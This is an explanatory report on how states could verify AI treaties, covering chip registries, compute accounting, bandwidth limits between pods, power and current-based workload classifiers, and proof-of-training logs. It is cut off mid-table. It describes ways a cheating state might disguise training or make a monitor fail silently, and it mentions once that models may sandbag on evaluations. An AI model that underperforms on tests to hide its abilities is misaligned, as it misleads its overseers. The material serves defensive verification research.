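# Treaty verification and the design of inspectable AI systems

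## What an AI agreement would have to check

Verification is the part of a treaty that lets each party check whether the others are complying. Arms-control treaties have relied on it for decades. Since about 2020, researchers in a small field have studied how it could work for artificial intelligence (AI), in case states ever agree to limit how they train or use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

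States would want such tools because they compete. A government that slows its own AI work while a rival carries on may end up weaker and no safer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A deal that both sides want can therefore fail only because neither can check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about one-sided restraint, but also notes that rival powers have cooperated before when a shared danger looked extreme enough.

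### The computing that a treaty would cover

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on example data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The file of weights is, for most practical purposes, the model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Inference means running the trained model to produce an output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of software. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

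Both kinds of job, or workload, run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic that models need. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres and wire them together so that they can work on one task. People usually measure a training run's size by the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set 10²⁶ FLOP as the size at which companies had to report a run to the government. At the 40% rate, a run of that size needs about 70 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips for nine and a half months or 100,000 chips for a month.

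Verification is conceivable only because this equipment is bulky and physical. Harack and colleagues argue that it is easier to place checkable controls on chips than on data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. Data and algorithms travel as files and ideas. Scher and Thiergart add that the chip supply chain is narrow, so there are few places to watch. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, which covers the leading models and excludes smaller projects.

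### A rule for the United States and China

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set number of FLOP unless it declares the run and lets the other side monitor it. No such rule exists, and the closest published proposal is stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, propose that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust one another.

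A FLOP threshold is a crude tool. Governments use it because the size of a training run is sometimes a fair proxy for the risk a model poses, and because it can be expressed as a number. Better algorithms make it less reliable, since they let a developer get the same abilities from less computation. Baker and colleagues separate the question of whether a state can verify that a model took fewer than X operations to train from the question of whether staying below X makes anybody safer. Verification research deals with the first question, so a state could verify compliance perfectly and still have the wrong rule.

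The prover is the state or company whose computing is under examination, and the verifier is the party that checks its claims. The verifier might be a rival state or an international inspectorate. Under the US-China rule, each country would prove its own compliance and check the other's.

The process starts with a declaration, the prover's statement of what its chips did or will do. A declaration alone is only a claim, and the prover could rewrite the records behind it after learning which ones the verifier wants to see. A commitment prevents this. The prover combines each record with a secret random number, runs the result through a mathematical function that returns a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the verifier. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the record, and nobody can feasibly find a different record that gives the same one. If the verifier later asks for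 the record, it recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one it was given. A match shows that the record has not changed since the prover committed to it, though the record may have been false from the start.

### Four facts

To know whether the other side is following the rule, a verifier has to find out which chips exist, what they ran, whether the declared result is true, and what the model can do. This list is based on Baker and colleagues, who divide the problem into four subgoals, two about declared uses of chips and two about undeclared uses.

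| Fact | What it means under the US-China rule | Violation it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist | The verifier's list contains every large stock of AI chips | A hidden data centre |
| What they ran | Declared workloads account for the listed chips' time | A secret training run in a known data centre |
| Whether the declared result is true | The stated code, data and computation produced the stated model | A run larger than declared, or a substitute model handed over for testing |
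| What the model can do | Tests of the model are genuine and informative | A dangerous model that passes as a harmless one |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on spotting secret data centres. They argue that such sites may be hard to detect, and that improving methods of distributed training let many separate sites act as one. Distributed training also makes it harder to check what the chips ran. A state that wanted to break the rule would be unlikely to use its largest and best-known facility, and might instead spread the work over sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that monitoring may have to reach fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency.

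A prover can show that a certain job ran on a certain chip. It is harder to show that nothing else ran and that no other chips exist, because that requires accounting for every chip and all the work it did. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies matter most here, since a cheat would leave a hidden site out of the records.

Checking whether a declaration is true is a narrower, more technical matter. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, builds verification equipment and so has a stake in the subject. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that a verifier might check. One is that a set of chips is doing only inference, not training. If the check also covers which models those chips may run, it is inference-only verification. Another is that training is using agreed code and data, which is the core of training verification. A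 verifier can check claims this specific against records.

The US-China rule counts operations, so checking it does not strictly require knowing what a model can do. But models' abilities are the reason anyone would want the rule, and a more ambitious agreement would refer to them directly. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test powerful models for risks to international security before releasing them widely. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties with such tests: the verifier must be sure it has the right model, the testing must be secure for both sides, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to. Cryptography and secure hardware can help with the first two, but the third depends on a science of evaluation that Scher and Thiergart describe as still in its early stages.

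### What "inspectable" means

An AI system is inspectable when an outsider can check stated facts about it at an acceptable cost and level of disclosure. For an agreement between states, those facts are whichever of the four in the table the agreement's rule depends on. "System" here means more than the model, because most of the four facts concern the chips, the software that schedules them and the records they leave. A system can also be partly inspectable. For example, a data centre may keep excellent records of its training runs but none of its inference.

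The conditions on cost and disclosure are needed because a prover could otherwise satisfy a verifier by handing over everything. No state would do that, because model weights, training data and code are commercially and militarily valuable, and governments especially don't want a rival's inspectors to see them. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Amodo describes the usual answer, "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and the prover keeps the rest private. A system is therefore not inspectable for treaty purposes if the only way to check a training run is to give the rival a copy of the weights.

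"Inspectable" is easy to confuse with "interpretable", "transparent" and "open". A model is interpretable if people can understand why it produces its outputs. A developer is transparent if it tells outsiders a good deal about what it does, but even a long and candid report on a training run is still a declaration, which readers may be unable to test. A model is open, in the common sense of "open-weight", if anyone can download its weights. Openness makes it much easier to find out what a model can do, because anyone can run tests on it, but it doesn't show a verifier how much computation went into the model or what else the same chips were doing that year.

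Two extreme cases show how far inspectable and interpretable can come apart.

Suppose nobody understands how a model works, but the verifier can reproduce every computation on the chips that trained and ran it. The developer has committed to complete records, and any step the verifier repeats gives the declared result. The verifier can then establish what those chips ran and whether the declaration is true, though it still has to look elsewhere for hidden chips, as it would with any model. This system is inspectable under a rule that counts FLOP, but only partly inspectable under a rule about dangerous abilities, because tests can miss things even when the verifier is certain it is testing the right model. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability, among the unsolved problems of evaluation.

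A model that researchers understand thoroughly is still close to useless for checking the US-China rule if its chips keep no logs. The researchers can explain why it gives each answer and what it could and could not be made to do, so the verifier learns a lot about the copy it sees. But the verifier cannot tell whether the training run stayed under the threshold, whether the same chips trained a second model afterwards, or whether this model is the one the developer actually uses.

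Understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for checking a limit on computation. It would help most in determining what a model can do, where the other tools are weakest. The more an agreement depends on abilities or intentions, the more checking compliance would overlap with understanding the model.

### Cheats who fear being caught

How much checking is enough depends on who is being checked. Cryptographers traditionally worked with two kinds of opponent: a "semi-honest" one, who follows the procedure but tries to learn secrets from it, and a "malicious" one, who will do anything. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell defined a type in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but only if detection is unlikely. This reasonably describes a state that has signed a treaty and wants to keep its benefits. Such a state may have great skill and a large budget, as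 Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues both assume, but the prospect of exposure restrains it.

Against such an opponent the verifier need not check everything. It can check a random sample. Suppose that it examines a share p of the prover's records, choosing each one independently and at random, and that k of the records are false. Any single false record escapes with probability 1 − p. All k of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

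1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the verifier checks one record in a thousand (p = 0.1%) and the prover has falsified 100 records, the chance of detection is under 10%. It rises to about 50% with 700 false records, 95% with 3,000, and 99% with 4,600. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p false records, so checking ten times as many records catches a fraud a tenth of the size with the same probability. The chance of detection doesn't depend on the total number of records, but the verifier's workload does, and 0.1% of a billion records is still a million checks.

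Sampling works well for a rule about large training runs, because a large violation takes a lot of chip time and should leave many false entries. It works poorly when the prover can cheat by forging one record, such as a decisive test result. A verifier that samples one record in a thousand will miss that forgery 999 times in 1,000, so the verifier needs to check every record of that kind.

The formula also depends on three conditions. The prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, or it could tidy up only those. The check must reliably detect false records. If it recognises a false record only half the time, the effective sampling rate is p/2. The records must also be complete, because sampling can't reveal a workload the prover never recorded. The verifier therefore has to establish separately which chips exist and how their time is used. A prover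 might also refuse to produce a requested record. Baker and colleagues observe that inspectors can presume a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation.

Whether a 95% chance of detection is enough depends partly on the stakes. Let d be the chance of detection, G what the prover gains if it gets away with cheating, and L what it loses if it is caught. On average, the prover gains from cheating only if (1 − d)G is greater than dL. At d = 95%, the gain must be more than 19 times the loss. That would be a comfortable margin for most treaties, but it is less comfortable if a government believes that one secret training run would give it a lasting advantage over everyone else, because G may then be so large that no plausible penalty matches it. Sampling does not deter such a government, which is therefore no longer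 a covert adversary in the useful sense, but it may still give the other side a warning.

### What the surveys conclude

Three long surveys have tried to judge whether all this is feasible. They are more optimistic about what could exist than about what does.

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that verifying many international agreements on AI is probably feasible, even at short notice, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. They say the vast majority of the approaches they describe would first need years of research and development, but they think physical access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology.

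Harack and colleagues (2025) rated whether several types of agreement could be verified, both if states implemented them immediately and after five years of serious effort. They rated rules on computation in data centres, which include the US-China rule, "no" today and "yes" after five years. They think one workable scheme would need narrow-purpose checking hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run confidential computations. They were less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, rating their verifiability as very limited now and limited even after five years.

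Harack and colleagues' "no" seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart's view that states could manage verification at short notice. Much of the difference probably comes from their assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work without exposing it. Under those conditions, letting inspectors walk around a data centre solves fewer problems.

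Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but they expect that the party being verified could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until substantial further research is done. They think the layers that depend on people could start soon, but that their effectiveness is uncertain.

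The agreement among these three surveys deserves slightly less weight than it would if they had no authors in common. Aaron Scher contributed to the Harack report, and Miles Brundage is an author of both that report and Baker's.

A fourth paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), is notable because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. They examine how to turn general goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Read alongside the earlier surveys, these terms suggest a division between checking by people and institutions, by technical evidence about a computation, and by equipment in the data centre. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding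 arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities and industry.

Some of the testing has begun. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. These experiments run on racks of servers rather than across the data centres of two rival states.

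### What states have agreed by December 2026

None of the main international AI commitments made in 2026 gives one state a technical way to check another's training or use of AI.

The United States and China have come closest to a direct arrangement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these steps have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps meant to keep rivals from misreading each other. Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods. Shared methods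 could one day help the two sides agree on what a model can do, but they do not show which model the other side is running.

According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the presidents also agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no way of checking the pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge also concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain difficult.

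In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Finding out how dangerous a system is differs from verifying that a state has kept its word, and the call for a framework leaves open who would do the latter and how.

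Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month that the agreement sets no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so it cannot give either country a way to check the other.

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord gives no foreign government a role, but its outside audits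 might get companies used to keeping records that outsiders can examine, which would be somewhat useful for a later treaty.

The laboratories have gone further in their public statements. Amodo recounts that on 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits, revised over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he objected that the measure is easy to game. Even with a better measure, a verifier would have only a figure that a company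 had published about itself. To rely on it, a rival state would need to know that the figure is correct, that it belongs to the company's most capable model, and that no larger model is being trained elsewhere.

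## Compute accounting and telling training from inference

A verifier that knows where the chips are still has to find out what they were used for. In compute accounting, the verifier adds up the chip-hours the prover had available (one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour), subtracts those the prover can explain, and checks whether the rest would be enough for a violation.

Cloud companies already bill in chip-hours, so much of the necessary data exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use cloud providers' allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to estimate how much computation each large customer received. They would multiply a chip's peak speed by the number of chips, the seconds they were active and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reached. A treaty also requires comparing the supply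 of computation with its declared uses, and Baker and colleagues call this whole exercise "compute accounting".

### Keeping the books

Compute accounting starts with a registry of chips. Scher and Thiergart would have operators register every AI chip they own, with its location, and update the entry whenever a chip changes hands. They think this could start within a year. Inspectors would check the identifiers on the chips against the registry. At least until chips can prove their own location, cameras and monitored exits would make it hard to remove them after the inspection. New chips can be registered at the factory, but the verifier has to find those that companies have already bought, and any chip it misses will be left out of every later calculation.

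Next, the prover declares how every chip-hour was used, including hours when chips were idle or awaiting repair, and gives the verifier a commitment to the records. The verifier checks a random sample of the declarations, for instance by re-running some of the work or comparing it with physical measurements. It then calculates the most work the chips could have done in the unexplained hours.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips over a 30-day month:

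10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

Suppose the verifier accepts 6.8 million of these as inference. The other 0.4 million might be idle time, failed jobs, poor record-keeping or secret training. The verifier assumes the worst, which is that all of them went into one secret run at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

400,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the treaty's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, that month's unexplained hours are too few for a violation. But a training run can last several months, and seven such months would reach the threshold. The agreement therefore has to set the accounting period. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over a whole year, the unexplained hours could average only about 230,000 a month, or 3.2% of the total instead of 5.6%.

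Assuming peak speed is cautious, because real training typically runs at 40% of peak, and at that rate the prover would need 18 months. But a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published figures for Nvidia's A100, which range from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A treaty would therefore have to state which operations count. If it counted a format in which the chips in the example ran twice as fast, the bound would double, and four months would be enough.

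The figure of 6.8 million verified hours is also uncertain, because the verifier has checked only a sample. If it examines 1,000 chip-hours at random and finds them all genuine, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the declared hours, or about 20,000, are false. That hardly changes the result. With 100 checks, the limit rises to 3%, or about 200,000 hours, and the largest possible secret run grows by half.

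Declarations may state how many operations a job needed, whereas the registry counts hours. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to reconcile the two. The verifier can convert the declared operations to hours by dividing them by the speed an efficient operator would achieve. It can use power measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then compare that total with the declared one. Or it can ignore operations and count the hours in which a chip's physical behaviour matched that of a job the verifier has already checked.

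Each conversion has to err against the prover, which can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose a declared training job took 10²⁴ operations. If the verifier assumes that a good operator reaches 50% of peak speed, it will credit the job with about 556,000 chip-hours. If the operator reached only 40%, the job took 694,000, and a fifth of those chip-hours are unexplained. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job strictly needs, and a cheat might be able to exploit the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the prover reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps in return for payment, because this would mean giving away technology.

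### Limiting the links between chips

Checking declared workloads by re-running them requires access to code and weights, which governments will be reluctant to give. Workload classification aims to tell training from inference without reading the code. Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about a version in which the operator divides its chips into small groups, or pods, and restricts how much data can pass between them, so that the pods cannot work together on a large training run. This version doesn't require observing the computation.

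Training moves far more data in and out of a pod than inference does. Developers commonly divide a training run so that each pod holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. The pods then combine their gradients, which are the proposed adjustments to the weights. Every weight has its own gradient, so each exchange is about as large as the model. During inference, a pod only receives requests and returns answers as tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

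Scher and Thiergart calculate the bandwidth a pod of chips would need for training and for inference with Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the gradients come to about 810 gigabytes. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so a pod of 128 chips would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, the same pod would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

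Distributed training narrows the gap. Researchers have found that pods can exchange gradients less often and compress them heavily. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 100-fold reduction in bandwidth from each improvement, which brings the requirement for training down to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. Text inference would still fit within that limit, but even training with both improvements would run about 100 times too slowly.

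These figures are an illustration, and a real limit would need current data from developers. It would also need exceptions, because loading the model onto a pod at one megabit per second would take about 75 days. The operator would therefore need a fast connection for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might not fit under the limit. Other ways of dividing a model between pods need less communication than exchanging gradients, and with those methods the gap between training and inference is closer to a factor of 1,000. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no hidden channel connects the pods.

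Even so, the method needs little new technology, and inspectors could check it by looking at cables and cameras. Scher and Thiergart expect it could be ready in less than two years. Its main political weakness is that a government leaving the agreement could quickly reconnect the pods. Chips that can run models but are very bad at training them would be a more lasting restriction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the report, notes that some chips now sold for inference would probably be inefficient at training large models, but that a determined state might train on them anyway. The institute therefore wants chips designed specifically to prevent such training.

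### Measuring power and current

Every operation uses electricity, so a meter on the power supply should put some limit on how much computation a prover can hide. If the meter is outside the chip, the prover's software cannot alter its readings. Kimpson and colleagues measured this limit and found that it is weak when based on power readings alone.

Electricity use is an imprecise measure of computation because operations need different amounts of energy. On an A100, the researchers measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format and less on the data. The same electricity could therefore power a few energy-intensive operations or many efficient ones. Their result is the largest hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude, divided by everything the chip could have done at full speed in its declared number format. If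 the verifier knows that format and otherwise has only the meter, the worst case is 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. Real cheating may be unable to reach this upper bound, but the researchers reached 0.41 when they tried to cheat the meter themselves.

The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the declared work and measure the resources it should have used, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the kind of work a cheat would hide and the power that a chip draws apart from its calculations. Both figures require knowing the chip's clock speed, which verifiers have no deployable way to observe. Without it, the bound stays near 1. Nobody has shown that the 0.059 bound carries over from a single chip to the data centre in the example. Even if it did, about 425,000 chip-hours would remain unverified, slightly more than the 0.4 million left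 unexplained in the books.

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In a large cluster, the chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, and the cycle restarts about once a second. Inference lacks this regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

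*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter for a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most successful one escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation. The method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm, because it detects a regular cycle rather than training itself.

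*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, on real hardware. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguises that were not among its labelled examples. The readings also come from the prover's own chips, so the method works only if the hardware prevents the prover from falsifying them.

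Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping an external current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule aimed at a specific trace of training raised that rate to at least 98%.

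This level of accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. If that rate held in a data centre with 10,000 chips running only inference, about 300 would look suspicious at any moment. A verifier can demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but it will then miss more real training.

### Comparing chips with a recording of permitted work

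These classifiers learn from examples of training, including any disguises their designers thought of. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead that inspectors get temporary access to the prover's data centre and record the physical signature of each permitted job. Afterwards, they look for anything that departs from the recordings. A cheat would then have to imitate a particular permitted job, which is harder than looking unlike training. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach with external sensors in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, having found no earlier experiment that did so.

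Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was idling and inference with a small language model of 168 million weights. Kimpson recorded the two phases of inference, reading the prompt and generating the answer, separately because they load the chip differently. Other recordings covered ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI work.

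The analysis divided the current into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of the signal. Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest, a statistical model, to windows of permitted work only. The model repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a window a higher score, meaning more unusual, the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the score above which the monitor would flag a window. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the monitor raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows.

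Although the monitor was fitted without examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a separate day of recordings, with training hidden inside permitted inference in episodes of five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188 scored episodes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. All the episodes used the same kind of disguise.

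The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is promising, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It spent less than half an hour on inference, too little to show how often false alarms would occur in normal use, and the data are compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips.

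The monitor also depends on a reference recording that is complete and honestly made. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake. A subtler gap in the reference made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising an alarm. The monitor can fail in the same way if the operator runs training while the inspectors are recording, because it then treats training as normal.

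Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and be sure of what the chip was running. They would also need to record several sessions, because a monitor using a short reference recording from one day flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on work the verifier knows is training. The working monitor flagged all of this work, while the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%. A monitor can still pass this test and miss training that looks more like the permitted work.

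An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm on Kimpson's monitor sounded almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also sounded for a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Investigators would have to find out what had happened, as nuclear inspectors do when they find an anomaly. Conventional classifiers name the type of work, but they can mislabel work that is unfamiliar to them. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers labelled all of Kimpson's permitted prompt-reading as training.

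The experiment used one chip and one small model, and its disguises did not adapt to the monitor. It also left out the kind of disguise on which earlier classifiers had performed worst. A commercial data centre serves many models under changing demand, and Kimpson did not test how large the reference would have to be for such a data centre.

### What the operator would have to change

Each method works better if the operator builds and runs its data centre with verification in mind.

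| Method | What it asks of the operator |
|---|---|
| Compute accounting | A logged use for every chip-hour, and jobs that run at a predictable efficiency |
| Bandwidth limits | Fixed networks, with small pods, slow links between them and supervised periods of faster access |
| Power and current sensing | Room for outside sensors, clock speeds that the verifier can observe, and known number formats |
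| Comparison with recorded work | A short list of stable workloads, declared in advance and recorded again when they change |

Running inference in separate clusters would make it easier to detect training. If a building only ever serves a few known models, the verifier can apply one simple test to all its chips, and any sign of training is a violation. If the same chips are used for both training and inference, the verifier has to identify each job and when the chips switch between them. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that operators could move non-AI work to ordinary processors, so that the verifier does not have to account for it. Separate clusters would, however, give operators less freedom to shift chips between jobs as demand changes.

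Keeping workloads stable may be the harder request to meet, because developers change their models and software often. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors need access to the code whenever a new type of job has a new signature. How often they would need it depends on how similar the signatures of related jobs turn out to be. If a small update leaves the signature unchanged, the burden is manageable.

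### Why FLOP thresholds weaken

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that a developer can train below the threshold is safe enough to leave alone. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and more efficient algorithms threaten the second.

Suppose that each year, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is less than the 1.44 × 10²⁴ left unexplained in a single month in the example. Equally accurate accounts could then no longer rule out the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Governments could lower the threshold, but each reduction would leave less room for error in the accounts.

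Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets much lower thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. This would slow the erosion of the thresholds, but inspectors would have to check what researchers are working on as well as how chips are used.

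Unexplained hours at many sites can add up to one distributed training run. If 100 data centres like the one in the example each had 0.4 million hours missing, together they could hide up to 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A verifier would have to add up the missing hours across the whole country, and low-bandwidth training makes it harder to argue that the sites could not have worked together. The same problem arises with chips rented from several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run this way with splitting bank deposits to stay below reporting limits. The paper warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving, though it is unclear whether distributed methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

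*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends requiring registration of any cluster above a set computing speed or amount of chip memory, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. A memory threshold could help because training a large model takes a lot of memory, however slowly it is done. But if governments set the thresholds lower, inspectors will have to visit more places with little connection to advanced AI.

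Training thresholds also don't cover what developers do with models afterwards. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from further training of existing models or from inference. They also suggest that most of the cost of making a new model could one day come from using existing models to generate its training data. A verifier could then correctly classify 6.8 million chip-hours as inference and still overlook most of the work that went into the new model.

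Lower thresholds also require more precision than compute accounting can usefully provide. At peak speed, the 10,000 chips in the example would reach 10²² FLOP in less than 17 minutes. To rule out one unapproved run of that size in a month, the prover would have to account for more than 99.96% of its chip-hours. No operator is likely to keep records that complete, so at that threshold the verifier would have to depend mainly on restrictions that make training impractical, such as slow links between pods.

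## Proof-of-training logs

Compute accounting limits how much work a prover could have hidden, but it doesn't show whether the prover described its declared runs truthfully. Under the US-China rule, a prover might declare a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that took three times as many. A proof-of-training log is meant to expose this kind of lie. The prover records enough about the run for the verifier to repeat any part of it, and the verifier repeats a few parts chosen at random.

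### What the log contains

Training starts from random weights, and each step adjusts them using one batch of examples. Apart from small rounding differences between chips, the result of a step depends only on the state of the run before that step, the batch and the software, so the log has to preserve all three.

| Item | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Training code and hyperparameters (settings such as how far each step moves the weights) | They define the calculation in each step |
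| The data, in the order the run used them | They are the input to each step |
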